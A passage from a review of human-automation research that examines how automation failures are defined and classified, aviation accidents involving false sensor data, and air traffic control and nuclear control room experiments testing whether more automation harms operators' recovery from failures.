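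Jamieson and Skraaning reply that automation depends on the equipment and sensors around it. The procedure system could not continue while the valve was open, so for the crew it had stopped working. Endsley largely accepts the other four objections but sides with Jamieson and Skraaning here, and considers the stuck valve representative of many automation failures. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) give a reason to agree in *Framing Automation and Human Error*. Operators care about what the automation does for them, so they see any loss of its support as an automation failure, even if the broken part is a sensor or a motor.

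That is a good argument for calling the event an automation failure, but it does not make the event a good test of the trade-off hypothesis. The hypothesis predicts harm when an operator who has stopped following a process has to notice that the machine has gone wrong. Here the procedure system halted at a step, which gave the crews a strong hint about where to look. If it had reported the open valve as closed and carried on, they would have had no such hint.

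### Three cases of false data

*The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2024) reviews three aviation cases: Qantas flight 72, Turkish Airlines flight 1951 and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. In all three, automation received false data and acted on it.

Qantas flight 72 was flying from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008 when alarms signalled that the Airbus A330 was both stalling and flying too fast, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine* (2025). The autopilot disconnected, and the altitude and speed indicators jumped around. Citing the Australian investigation, van Paassen and colleagues explain that the aircraft's electronics had sent some data with the wrong label. This gave the flight control computers brief false values for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. A high value means that the aircraft may be about to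 stall. The software checked for bad data but missed these errors because they were so brief. The computers pushed the nose down, and the sudden drop injured more than 100 people.

Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737, was approaching Amsterdam on 25 February 2009 when an instrument that measures height above the ground gave a reading near zero. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, cut the power as if the aircraft were about to touch down. The aircraft had joined the path to the runway from above, so the crew expected low power at first and had little reason to question it. The autopilot was still following the path and kept raising the nose to stay on it. The aircraft slowed until it stalled, and the crash killed nine people.

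The 737 MAX had a new function called MCAS, which was meant to push the nose down when the aircraft was close to a stall. It acted if the angle of attack was high, the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted. As van Paassen and colleagues describe it, MCAS adjusted the tail for 8.5 seconds at a time and repeated this as long as the three conditions held. On a Lion Air flight in 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in 2019, a sensor falsely showed a high angle while the aircraft was climbing normally. Once the flaps were in and the autopilot was off, MCAS began to push the nose down. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

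Boeing's designers and test pilots had expected crews to handle an MCAS failure with an existing checklist for runaway trim, in which the tail adjustment moves on its own. But the false reading set off many other alarms, so the pilots were already trying to diagnose several problems when the nose went down. Van Paassen and colleagues point out that a person watching the angle of attack would have suspected the sensor, because a stalling aircraft does not accelerate and climb normally. The pilots' instruments did not show this angle. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare two sensors, do nothing if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more, and act only once for each high reading.

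These cases are strong evidence against limiting automation failure to breakdowns of the automation itself. That definition would exclude the 737 MAX crashes, because MCAS did what its designers programmed it to do. But the cases do less to defend the nuclear experiment. In all three, the automation took a harmful action because of false information, whereas in the experiment the procedure system stopped because a valve really was open. Both can count as automation failures under a broader definition without being equally hard for a crew to handle.

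The cases also do not clearly support the trade-off hypothesis. The Turkish Airlines crash fits it best, since the crew did not notice in time that the aircraft was slowing. In the Qantas and 737 MAX cases, the autopilot was already off when the nose went down. The Qantas pilots had little chance to prevent such a sudden movement, however closely they were watching. The 737 MAX pilots were confused about what the aircraft was doing, but they were flying by hand and struggling with alarms, not passively monitoring.

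A higher DOA probably made these failures worse, though more directly than the hypothesis describes. If the false reading on the 737 MAX had only switched on a warning light, the crew would have had a false alarm. Because MCAS could also move the tail, they had to counteract its effect on the aircraft. Automation that acts by itself can do more damage when it is wrong, even if the operator is fully alert. Researchers who measure only the final outcome of an experiment could therefore find that failures are worse at a higher DOA and wrongly attribute this to lost SA.

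### From two definitions to a taxonomy

Jamieson and Skraaning object to two definitions of automation failure, both from papers that Wickens and Angelia Sebok co-wrote. The narrow one, which Jamieson and Skraaning find in the 2020 critique of their experiment, counts only failures of the support system itself. The broad one, from Sebok and Wickens's 2017 paper, counts any automation behaviour that the operator did not expect. By the broad definition, the nuclear procedure system would seem to have failed if the crew did not expect it to stop, whatever the cause.

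Although the narrow definition excludes the accidents above, the broad one covers too much. A student pilot who has not yet learned how an autopilot works will often be surprised by it, and it would be odd to call each surprise an autopilot failure. The broad definition also makes experiments hard to compare, because one researcher could switch the automation off, another could give it false data and a third could train people badly, and all three would say they had studied automation failure.

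Jamieson and Skraaning therefore proposed a taxonomy with three categories. The infusion pump examples in the table are invented.

| Category | What goes wrong | Infusion pump example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary automation failure | Part of the automation breaks, has a programming error or loses power | The pump's motor stops |
| Systemic automation failure | The automation works poorly with its sensors, other equipment or other automation, or meets conditions it was not designed for | A pressure sensor slips, and the pump raises the dose |
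| Human-automation interaction breakdown | The design does not suit the people who use it | The pump changes to another mode without making this clear |

They separate human and organisational slips and misconceptions, such as switching a function off by accident or misunderstanding it because of poor training, from the problems that automation causes. The stuck valve fits best under systemic failures, since the procedure system was intact but the equipment it relied on was not.

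The journal published fifteen invited commentaries on the article. In their reply, Jamieson and Skraaning revised the taxonomy to include many of the suggestions. They agreed that one proposed addition, designers' failure to foresee how their system would be used, should have been there from the start. Van Paassen and colleagues give a recent example of this failure. When a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, a device automatically opened the cockpit door because the cabin had lost pressure. The device worked as intended, but the cockpit door slammed into a lavatory door and blocked it, which apparently nobody had foreseen.

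Other suggestions extended existing entries. A loss of power could include hydraulic and pneumatic power as well as electricity. Automation could hide unusual control conditions as well as broken parts, by compensating for them until someone switched it off. A crew could also forget to switch a function on. Jamieson and Skraaning found that, with such additions, each entry became more complicated and some applied to only one industry. They describe the taxonomy as scaffolding for designing experiments, which researchers can discard once it has served that purpose.

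### Do the categories predict how people respond?

The categories overlap, even for the accidents that inspired them. In their reply, Jamieson and Skraaning describe the Turkish Airlines crash as both a systemic failure and an interaction breakdown, because the automation was operating in conditions its designers had not planned for and had entered a mode the crew did not expect. Van Paassen and colleagues propose four categories of their own. They discuss Qantas flight 72 under basic failures, such as broken sensors and faulty calculations, but add that the software's design also contributed.

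Loft asked how a hidden fault in the automation's logic, which counts as systemic, differs from a hidden mode, which counts as an interaction breakdown. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that designers usually create hidden modes on purpose, however unwisely, whereas logic faults are unintentional. This distinction is clear for an engineer who has to correct the design, but less useful for predicting what an operator will do, because in either case the operator sees a machine behave strangely and does not know why.

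Endsley raises the objection that matters most for the trade-off hypothesis. The original taxonomy listed 13 kinds of failure, and Endsley sees no evidence that people respond to them differently. If people respond in much the same way, researchers can use whichever failure is easiest to stage. Jamieson and Skraaning concede that they have no evidence of different responses and say they are looking for it in simulator experiments with nuclear operators.

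A little evidence suggests that the type of failure can matter. Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* describes an experiment by Demir and colleagues in which teams of three took reconnaissance photographs with a remotely piloted aircraft. One member of each team worked for the researchers and played the part of an autonomous teammate. When a display failed to show location information, the other two worked around the problem by telling each other what they knew. When the supposed machine teammate misunderstood a request, the only solution was to repeat it, and they often gave up and went on to the next target without a photograph. Some participants assumed that the mistake was their own because they thought the machine should know better.

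This experiment compared a broken display with a confused teammate, and neither fits neatly into any of the three categories. People may have responded differently because a display and a teammate do different jobs, or because they expected more of the teammate. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that people will cope with different kinds of failure in the same way.

Sorting failures by what the operator can see and do may be more useful for predicting human responses. When a pump stops and sounds an alarm, the nurse knows to take over. When a pump keeps running on a false reading, the nurse gets no such signal but could still catch the error by taking the patient's blood pressure by hand. If the pump also resists attempts to change the dose, noticing the error is not enough to correct it. These differences do not match the taxonomy's categories, because a programming error and a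 slipped sensor could both leave the pump running at the wrong rate.

In *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, Mumaw (2024) also starts from what the operator can see. Mumaw argues that human factors specialists' main job is to specify how a display shows what automation is doing, both when it fails and when it works as designed but still causes an accident. For a flight crew, the display would show the automation's current targets, whether its data are valid and how to intervene. Jamieson and Skraaning consider this focus too narrow and say that researchers should first find out which failures recur. The two approaches are compatible, since someone designing a display for a false sensor reading needs to know that such readings occur.

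Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argues that the labels could influence where investigators place blame after an accident. "Automation failure" directs attention to the technology and "human performance challenges" to the operator, but neither label does much to hold an organisation or a regulator responsible for a known problem. Chiou doubts that progress in safety requires a taxonomy, but thinks that one could help people test systems before use. For that purpose, she would allow a single problem to have several labels. If nurses misunderstand a pump because of poor training, for instance, the designers may also have made it too hard to learn, and both the trainers and the designers should help to fix the problem.

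Cooke similarly questions the decision to separate human slips from the problems that automation causes. For example, a driver may expect too much of a car because its maker calls a feature "autopilot". Jamieson and Skraaning answer that they had already attributed most slips in their list to causes such as poor usability, bad training and fatigue, and they reworded some entries to make this clearer. But they kept slips as a separate group because a category that includes every bad outcome would not help anyone design an experiment.

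### The failures that driving researchers test

Dina Kanaan and Birsen Donmez used the taxonomy to find out which failures researchers actually study. In a 2024 commentary, they reported a review of 164 studies of automated driving, from which they classified 93 failure events. They counted 82 (88%) as interaction breakdowns, in which the automation entered an unexpected or hidden mode. Another 22 were takeover scenarios, in which the driver has to resume control, with causes that could be elementary failures. Only two were systemic failures. The three counts add up to more than 93, so some events must belong to more than one category. (The commentary gives the 22 as 20%, but 22 out of 93 is nearly 24%.)

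These results partly contradict Jamieson and Skraaning, who suspected that researchers almost always use a sudden, unexplained loss of function. By this count, interaction breakdowns are far more common in driving studies. But Kanaan and Donmez also found that many of the studies used similar takeover scenarios, which may not represent the variety of failures on real roads. They suggest the scenarios may be similar because researchers have to guess how a new technology will fail, lack the resources to build more realistic scenarios, don't need variety to answer their question, or choose what is convenient.

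The rarity of systemic failures in driving research matters more than the exact percentages, which depend on how someone sorts failures into overlapping categories. The accidents Jamieson and Skraaning consider most instructive all involved false data, but driving researchers have hardly tested such failures. The return-to-manual results in the 2014 meta-analysis have a similar gap, because they cover only cases in which the automation stopped completely. A driver who copes well when a car signals that it is handing over control might still not notice that the car is braking for an obstacle that does not exist.

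Experiments also differ from real work in when failures occur. Loft, who includes his own research in the criticism, notes that participants usually face a fixed number of failures at random times, so they can learn only how often the automation fails. In aviation and defence, he has seen people learn the circumstances in which a system is unreliable and predict when they will need to step in. Laboratory studies could therefore exaggerate the harm for experienced operators, but they could also understate it, because an operator who has learned when to expect trouble may be less prepared for a failure at any other time.

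### What 26 accidents and incidents can show

If experiments use unrealistic failures, accidents might seem to provide better evidence. Endsley argues that they show the problem occurring outside the laboratory, among experienced operators in complex work. The main source for this is Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, which lists 26 accidents and incidents. Endsley classified 58% of them, or 15 cases, as involving problems with SA or with being out of the loop. Confusion about the automation appeared in 27%, and difficulty in directing it in 36%. Some cases had more than one problem. (The 36% must be a slip or use a different total, because nine of 26 would be 35% and ten would be 38%.)

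Some accidents match the proposed mechanism closely. In 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami were absorbed in an apparent landing gear fault. A light push on the controls disengaged the autopilot's altitude hold, and the crew did not hear the warning before the aircraft crashed. In 1985, a China Airlines 747 lost power in one engine while the autopilot was flying. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limits, which hid the approaching loss of control from the crew. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft went into a steep dive before the crew recovered control. Bainbridge had warned two years earlier that automatic control could hide a developing fault in this way.

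In the 1992 Strasbourg crash, the crew apparently selected a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. Two years earlier, a pilot near San Diego had made almost the same error, but the crew caught it. In both cases, the automation followed the pilots' inputs. At Warsaw in 1993, the aircraft's logic did not register that the aircraft had landed on a wet runway, which delayed the systems that help it stop. More attentive monitoring might have helped at Strasbourg but would not have corrected the logic at Warsaw.

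Endsley replies that the trade-off hypothesis covers confusion and interaction problems as well as being out of the loop. That makes more of the accidents relevant but the hypothesis harder to test. If mistaken settings count as well as lost situation awareness, almost any accident involving a person and a machine could seem to support the hypothesis.

The 58% is also not an estimate of how common these problems are. Gawron took the cases from a 1996 report by a human factors team at the US Federal Aviation Administration and from the agency's collection of lessons from accidents. The table presents them as examples of human factors problems in the cockpit, so cases without such problems had little chance of appearing. Twenty-four of the 26 date from 1972 to 1996, and none of the three cases discussed earlier in this section is among them. Endsley found false inputs to the automation in only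 two of the 26 cases (8%), but the share might be higher in a list that included more recent accidents.

Other reviews in Gawron's report give very different impressions. The 1996 team found that incorrect settings accounted for 28% of the reports it analysed, while a lack of awareness of the automation's mode was a factor in 6%. The team noted that the 6% figure might be misleading, since pilots can hardly report what they did not notice. A review by Funk, Lyall and Riley collected complaints about cockpit automation from publications, accident reports and experts. Of these citations, 2% concerned pilots being out of the control loop and 23% concerned poorly designed interfaces. All these percentages depend on where the reviewers looked and how they defined the problems, and none of them measures risk.

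Even a complete list of accidents could not test the trade-off hypothesis without information about the flights that ended safely. The number of accidents per flight depends on two things:

accidents per flight = failures per flight × probability that a failure leads to an accident

The hypothesis predicts that the last term rises with the degree of automation. The invented figures below show why accident and flight counts alone cannot test this.

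| | Lower DOA | Higher DOA, case A | Higher DOA, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 10 million | 40 million | 40 million |
| Automation failures | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Accidents after a failure | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Accidents per million flights | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Failures that lead to an accident | 1% | 2% | 0.5% |

The more automated aircraft have half as many accidents per flight as the less automated ones, although they account for two-thirds of the 30 accidents, which might suggest that automation is dangerous if the number of flights were ignored. The lower accident rate does not refute the hypothesis, because it is the same in both cases. Crews of the more automated aircraft are twice as likely to crash after a failure in case A, as the hypothesis predicts, but half as likely in case B. Since the accidents and flights are identical, only the number of failures that crews handled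 safely can distinguish the two cases.

Such numbers are hard to obtain. For the fault on Qantas flight 72, RealKM (2017), a website about knowledge management, reports three known occurrences in more than 128 million hours of operation of the affected units, or about one in every 43 million hours. The fault is extremely rare, but this count does not show whether a less automated aircraft would have been easier to control when the fault occurred, and three occurrences provide almost no basis for comparison.

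A fair comparison would also need aircraft that differ in DOA but are otherwise similar. Newer aircraft tend to be more automated, but they also have better engines and warning systems, and their crews have had different training. Pilots also change the DOA during a flight by switching functions on and off. Gawron's list includes the 2013 crash at San Francisco of an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777, a highly automated aircraft. The pilot had unintentionally deactivated automatic airspeed control, and the crew did not monitor the speed adequately. To place this accident on a scale of DOA, a researcher would have to decide whether to rank the equipment on board, what was switched on, or what the crew believed was switched on.

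Gawron's report also includes a direct comparison, a small 1976 experiment in which Spady recorded where seven pilots looked while they flew approaches in a Boeing 737 simulator, both by hand and with an autopilot. By hand, they spent 73% of the time looking at the flight director, a display that shows how to steer. With the autopilot, this fell to 50%, and they looked at more instruments. Gawron cites this to support the view that people are poorly suited to long periods of monitoring, but it fits at least as well with the idea that automation frees attention for the rest of the cockpit. The autopilot did not fail, so the experiment cannot show which pilots would have recovered better from a failure.

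The accidents are also not independent of the hypothesis. Wickens's slides, *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, trace the field to aviation accidents and begin with the Eastern Air Lines crash in the Everglades, which also opens Gawron's list. Because researchers developed their ideas about automation partly by studying such accidents, finding the same pattern in them again is not a new test of the hypothesis.

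The accidents show that experienced crews, not just students in experiments, can lose track of an automated aircraft, with fatal results. This does not contradict Jamieson and Skraaning's claim that in complex work a higher DOA has no reliable effect on performance, workload or SA. A crew can lose track of an aircraft at several degrees of automation, and a list of accidents cannot show whether it happens more often at the higher ones.

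A simulator study could examine this by giving airline crews the false height reading from the Turkish Airlines flight. For some crews, the autothrottle would cut the power itself, and for others the same software would only recommend a power setting. Researchers could then count how many crews in each group noticed the error before the aircraft became dangerously slow.

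## Air traffic control and other laboratory experiments after 2014

Since the 2014 meta-analysis, researchers have run simpler versions of that comparison in the laboratory, mostly with students and often in simulated air traffic control. A controller has to spot conflicts between aircraft and resolve them. This task suits comparisons of DOAs because software can point out pairs of aircraft worth checking or move an aircraft itself.

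### Six missed conflicts

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, compared the two degrees of automation at the University of Western Australia, randomly assigning 102 students to each. After an hour of training and practice, every student worked through three 30-minute scenarios, accepting aircraft into a sector, handing them off and preventing conflicts.

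The lower-DOA aid highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. Some of these pairs would pass safely, so the student had to judge which ones would conflict and then act. The higher-DOA aid resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. Both aids dealt correctly with the same 24 of the 30 conflicts, and the students had to find and resolve the other six on their own.

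Students with the higher-DOA aid took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts, a moderate difference (0.46 standard deviations). They did not resolve significantly fewer of these conflicts (p = .14), and their workload was slightly but not significantly lower (p = .08). Griffiths and colleagues did not measure SA or how well the students detected conflicts while the aids worked. The experiment therefore supports one of the four predictions, and only for speed.

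Even the difference in speed has more than one possible explanation. Students with the lower-DOA aid more often intervened when a pair of aircraft would have passed safely, so they may have been quicker partly because they were more willing to act. They may also have been quicker because they resolved conflicts by hand throughout the experiment, while the other group did so only during practice and when the aid failed.

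An earlier experiment from the same laboratory found no such cost. Tatasciore, Bowden and colleagues (2019), in *The Benefits and Costs of Low and High Degree of Automation*, had students track vessels around a simulated submarine. The lower-DOA aid gathered and analysed information, and the higher-DOA aid recommended decisions. Late in the task, the aid disappeared or gave wrong advice. The higher-DOA aid improved performance and lowered workload while it worked, and when it failed, the students using it coped no worse than those using the lower-DOA aid. The two results may differ because the higher-DOA aid only made recommendations in the submarine task, but took action in the air traffic task. In the Berlin spacecraft experiment, too, manual performance suffered only when the machine had carried out the actions.

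Griffiths and colleagues also tested whether a student's state of mind predicted how well they coped with a failure. Every three minutes they paused the task and asked students to rate their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. When a student's workload was one point above their own average, the odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. A student who usually resolved 80% of them would then resolve about 70%. Among users of the higher-DOA aid alone, the odds fell by a factor of 1.51.

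This finding fits poorly with the idea that automation harms people by leaving them with too little to do, because students should then have done better when they were busier. But they may have felt busiest when the traffic was hardest, which would make conflicts easier to miss regardless of their state of mind. The results for trust are less consistent. In an earlier experiment by the same group, students responded more slowly after their trust in the higher-DOA aid had risen, but the 2025 experiment, which used the same aid, did not replicate this.

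### Two aids at once

In another experiment published in 2025, the same laboratory gave 192 people the lower-DOA aid, the higher-DOA aid or both, and let the automation fail only once. The table compares the number of people who missed the failure in each group with the number in the group that had only the higher-DOA aid.

| Aids provided | What failed | People who missed the failure |
|---|---|---|
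| Higher DOA | Higher DOA | Baseline |
| Both | Higher DOA only | 8 percentage points fewer |
| Both | Both | 15 points more |
| Lower DOA | Lower DOA | 42 points more |

When only the higher-DOA aid failed, people with both aids also noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than people without highlighting. A highlighted pair that stayed on a collision course was a visible sign that the software had failed. When both aids failed, that sign was missing. The researchers concluded that people relied on the highlighting to decide where to look, so they were less likely to check a pair that was not highlighted.

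If the four groups were the same size, the 8-point improvement in accuracy would represent only about four people, so it is uncertain. The 42-point difference would represent about 20 people, far too many to attribute to chance.

Whether to provide both aids depends on how often they fail together. Suppose that whenever the higher-DOA aid misses a conflict, the lower-DOA aid misses it too with probability q. Compared with the higher-DOA aid alone, adding the highlighting changes the share of failures that people miss, in percentage points, by

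−8 × (1 − q) + 15 × q = 23q − 8

This is below zero, meaning that people miss fewer failures, as long as q is less than about 35%. If two aids use the same altitude data, q could easily be higher, because one false reading would mislead both. A designer who wants the highlighting to be a backup therefore has to give it a separate source of information.

In the last row of the table, people missed a failure of the lower-DOA aid much more often than a failure of the higher-DOA aid, which is the opposite of what the trade-off hypothesis predicts. This result also seems to conflict with the 12.1-second delay that Griffiths and colleagues found at the higher DOA, although the aids were very similar. The number of failures might explain the conflict. Students who faced six failures, unlike people who faced only one, had a chance to learn that a pair without highlighting could still be dangerous.

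How well people cope with a failure may also depend on what the failed aid shows them. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes in more detail what appears to be the robot-arm experiment in the meta-analysis. Participants steered without automation, steered along a guidance line, or supervised an autopilot that followed the line. On the seventh trial, the line led into a table, and the alarm that should have warned of the hazard also failed. Participants using the autopilot did worst, while those who steered along the line themselves did little worse than those without automation.

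The wrong line led people towards a table they could see, and they were already watching the arm. In the air traffic task, the dangerous pair looked like any other traffic because the highlight was missing. A low DOA may therefore protect people from false guidance on something they are already watching, but not from an omission elsewhere.

### The interaction that the hypothesis predicts

A 2022 master's thesis at Wright State University tested the hypothesis with simulated drones. Every participant supervised the drones at low, medium and high DOA. The automation worked for one group and failed for the other. Performance differed between the DOAs and between the groups, but there was no significant interaction, so the effect of DOA did not measurably depend on whether the automation worked.

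The interaction is the result that matters for the trade-off hypothesis, as these invented scores show:

| | Low DOA | High DOA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No interaction** | | | |
| Automation works | 70 | 80 | +10 |
| Automation fails | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| **Trade-off** | | | |
| Automation works | 70 | 80 | +10 |
| Automation fails | 50 | 40 | −10 |

Only in the second half of the table does a higher DOA lower the score after a failure. The size of the interaction is the difference between the two changes:

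I = (R_high − R_low) − (F_high − F_low)

R is the score when the automation works and F is the score when it fails. I is 0 in the first half and 20 in the second. A trade-off always makes I positive, but I is also positive if more automation improves routine performance without changing failure performance.

The thesis therefore counts against the hypothesis, but not strongly. In this kind of experiment, the standard error of the estimate of I is twice that of the overall effect of DOA (the average of the two changes), so a study can be large enough to detect the overall effect and still miss a real interaction.

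*Level of automation and failure frequency effects on simulated lunar lander performance* (2014) also found no harm from more automation. It tested how well pilots recognised and diagnosed failures, using a measure called d′ that separates the ability to tell a failure from normal operation from a general readiness to report one:

d′ = z(share of failures reported) − z(share of false alarms)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations. A pilot who reported 90% of failures and raised false alarms 10% of the time would have a d′ of about 2.6. A pilot who reported every possible problem would catch more failures without being any better at recognising them. The level of automation had no significant effect on d′, but pilots who saw more failures were significantly better at diagnosing them.

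Other experiments leave out one of the combinations needed to calculate the interaction. Wickens describes work by Fitri Trapsilawati in Singapore with 48 people who had air traffic control experience. An automated aid gave them reliable recommendations for resolving conflicts until it recommended a climb that would bring the aircraft too close to a third one. Performance fell sharply, although much less for people who also had a display of the aircraft's altitudes. As Wickens acknowledges, the lower-DOA aid never failed, so the experiment can't show whether its failure would have done less harm.

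A 2026 simulation reported in *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* has the same gap. Controllers worked for eight minutes each with high automation, low automation, and high automation that malfunctioned, but low automation never malfunctioned. The malfunctions also always came last, so fatigue or practice could have affected how controllers responded to them.

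### Why the first failure is different

Loft's point that people often handle a first failure poorly and later ones better affects how to read nearly all of these experiments. Wickens explains the first-failure effect by how much people expect it. After hours of perfect automation, a failure comes as a complete surprise. The slides also set out a model of where operators look, which in simplified form is

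P(look) = salience − effort + expectancy + value

People look more often at a display that stands out, is easy to reach, is likely to show something new, and matters to their task. Operators expect errors less with each hour that passes without one, so they check less often. A failure raises that expectation again. According to Wickens, a model of this kind accurately predicted how much the failure would harm performance in the robot-arm experiment.

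An average over several failures can hide most of this effect. Suppose that 60% of people using a high DOA miss the first failure and 10% miss each of the next five, for an average miss rate of about 18%. With a low DOA, 30% miss the first failure and 10% miss each of the others, for an average of about 13%. The difference is 30 points at the first failure but only 5 points in the averages. If a system fails once in ten years, only the miss rate for the first failure is relevant to the person supervising it.

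Experience of failure does not always remove the difference between DOAs, though. In a pre-2014 air traffic experiment, *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness*, people took longer to detect an approaching collision after a failure if their automation had supported later stages. Their poorer awareness of the aircraft's altitudes and destinations statistically accounted for the delay. General Aviation News (2009) quoted the researcher behind what appears to be the same experiment, who had expected one failure to make people more cautious. When a second failure followed, those with more automation were still slower to notice it. The benefit of experience may therefore depend on the task, or require more than one failure.

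Researchers have a practical reason to show each participant many failures. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, a study of drivers whose car stops steering without warning, explains that reliable estimates require several repetitions of the same condition, but that participants can become highly practised at dealing with the few failures they see. If 48 participants each see one failure and half miss it, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. Researchers who want to study the first failure therefore need large groups, which are easier to recruit among students than among licensed operators.

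### Failures that follow a pattern

In the air traffic experiments, the aids miss conflicts for no reason that participants can see, which is the weakness Loft pointed out. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports a recent experiment with a more realistic pattern of errors. Participants steered a ship to avoid another vessel, with advice from an automated aid. The researchers measured the difficulty of each case by how closely the two ships would pass if the participant did nothing. When the ships would almost collide, it was hard to judge which way to turn. The researchers made the aid err more often in these cases, since real automation plausibly does the same.

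Concentrating an aid's errors in difficult cases could help operators or harm them. Operators can learn to check the aid in those cases, but they also find those cases hardest to judge themselves. Suppose that they catch 90% of the aid's errors in easy cases and 50% in difficult ones, and that the two kinds of case are equally common. They would catch 70% of the errors if these occurred at random, but only 60% if three-quarters occurred in difficult cases. An experiment with random failures would then overestimate how many of the aid's errors operators catch.

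Learning the pattern could make up for that loss only if operators can do the task well enough themselves to recognise a wrong answer. In *Operator selection for human-automation teaming*, people who were better at detecting aircraft conflicts by hand also responded faster and more accurately when automation failed. But much of the difference between people was unrelated to this skill, so selecting operators for it would not ensure that they catch the automation's mistakes.

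## Other nuclear control room experiments

The experiment with the stuck relief valve was one of a dozen projects on automation that the Halden research programme in Norway ran or joined between 1997 and 2017. Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed four of them, including that one, in their 2018 slides. Researchers in China and the United States have since run similar comparisons with students. Only one other Halden comparison agrees with the null result for failures, and it was tiny. The student experiments gave conflicting results on workload.

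### The Halden series

Ranking one system as more automated than another was a problem in the 1998 experiment. Researchers wrote six realistic scenarios, and two process experts and a nuclear engineer judged how automated each one was. The researchers believed that the level of automation and the task are inseparable in real work, so they let them vary together. A difference in performance between two scenarios could therefore be due to either.

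Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check the experts' judgements against records of what the plant's automatic devices had done. They counted how often the devices acted, added up how long they were active, and subtracted the work that operators had done in their place. The formulas gave conflicting rankings and did not reproduce the experts' judgements. These invented figures show how that can happen:

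| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic actions minus manual replacements | 12 − 2 = 10 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| Minutes of automatic activity minus minutes of manual work | 6 − 10 = −4 | 40 − 5 = 35 |

Scenario A is more automated when measured by frequency, but Scenario B is when measured by duration. Jamieson and Skraaning asked whether the level of automation is an abstraction with no basis in reality. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that it is a poor way to compare different tasks. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing several versions of one system on much the same task, as they did in two experiments in 2002.

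One of these experiments took place in a full-scope simulator at the French electricity company EDF. The published statistics are consistent with six people each using three versions of a computerised procedure system. Routine performance was more efficient with the automated procedures (p = .014), but the degree of automation had no significant effect on failure performance, SA or workload. The experiment therefore adds a second tau of 0 for failure performance, after the one from the air traffic controllers, and a tau of 1 for routine performance, which raises the average for experiments without students from .05 to .24.

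With only six participants, the zeros are weak evidence. In a simple comparison of two versions, an experiment of this size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 1.4 times the standard deviation of the differences between the versions. The participants also worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system, and people who ignore the automation are unlikely to fall out of the loop because of it. Jamieson and Skraaning describe the participants as mostly engineers on one slide and as licensed operators on another, so it is unclear whether the experiment tested experts.

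The other 2002 experiment, with licensed crews at Halden, supplied the data for the 2020 paper by Jamieson and Skraaning. In a 2018 article, they mention a forthcoming study of four levels of procedure automation with an effect size of .30 for SA, and the slides give the same figure for the Halden experiment. The two scenarios they later added to reach a power of .94 probably came from Halden too, since the EDF experiment seems to have compared only three versions. The 2020 paper and its extended reanalysis therefore count as one experiment, and the EDF experiment is the only other controlled comparison of DOAs among the four.

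The 2009 experiment used much more automation. A computer took the plant from a cold start to 50% of reactor power and did basic monitoring, while operators helped when systems failed. The operators had never worked with automation that ran the whole plant. To find moments when they had fallen out of the loop, Jamieson and Skraaning searched the data for unusually poor SA or task performance, then had experts examine the suspicious cases using video, simulator logs and interviews. A process expert had also pressed a button during the sessions whenever a crew seemed to lose track.

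This search left 17 probable cases out of 144. After the experts analysed them, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected declines in performance were absent. If the experts rejected all 17, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%, even assuming the 144 cases were independent. A search for outliers would also miss a moderate loss of awareness that affected everyone. Because the operators never ran the plant with less automation, the experiment shows that people can cope with a high DOA, but it does not show whether they cope as well as they would with a low one.

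### Emergency procedures on paper and on screen

In an experiment by Qing, Liu and colleagues (2021, *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance*), students lost awareness with much less automation than this. The 20 participants were studying nuclear engineering or related subjects but had never operated a plant. After three hours of training and at least three practice runs, each handled a ruptured steam generator tube on a four-screen control room simulator. In this accident, coolant from the reactor side leaks into the steam side and can escape into the environment.

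Every student worked with three kinds of procedure, in random order:

- Paper procedures, separate from the computer.
- Electronic procedures, which put images of the paper pages on a screen and added links between them.
- Computer-based procedures, which also displayed the readings and equipment needed for the current step.

The researchers froze each session once, at a random moment, and asked the students what was happening, what it meant and what would happen next. With computer-based procedures, the students' operating performance was about 22 points higher than with paper ones and their workload was lower, but their situation awareness scores were 16.5 percentage points lower. Most of that drop occurred between the electronic and computer-based versions. The students became worse at noticing the plant's current state and predicting its future, but their understanding of what the readings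 meant did not change significantly.

Qing and colleagues suggest that students with the computer-based version watched the procedure screen and neglected the other three. The statistical evidence for the decline is probably stronger than it looks, because the published confidence intervals imply that the researchers treated the 60 sessions as coming from 60 different people. That usually makes differences within the same people harder to detect.

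This result supports three of the four predictions, but it does not fit the boundary that Onnasch and colleagues proposed between automation that helps people understand and automation that helps them act. The computer only gathered and displayed information, which should have been the safer kind. The procedures always worked, so it is unknown whether the loss of awareness would have mattered in a failure. If the computer had displayed the wrong valve, a student who had stopped looking at the other screens might have missed the error.

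The fall in SA may not contradict the rise at Halden, where the more automated versions may have raised IPAQ scores by showing operators which readings mattered. Operators who then look less at other screens could do worse when asked about the state of the whole plant. A crew of three can also divide up the screens, whereas each student had to watch all four alone.

### Consent or veto in a power loss

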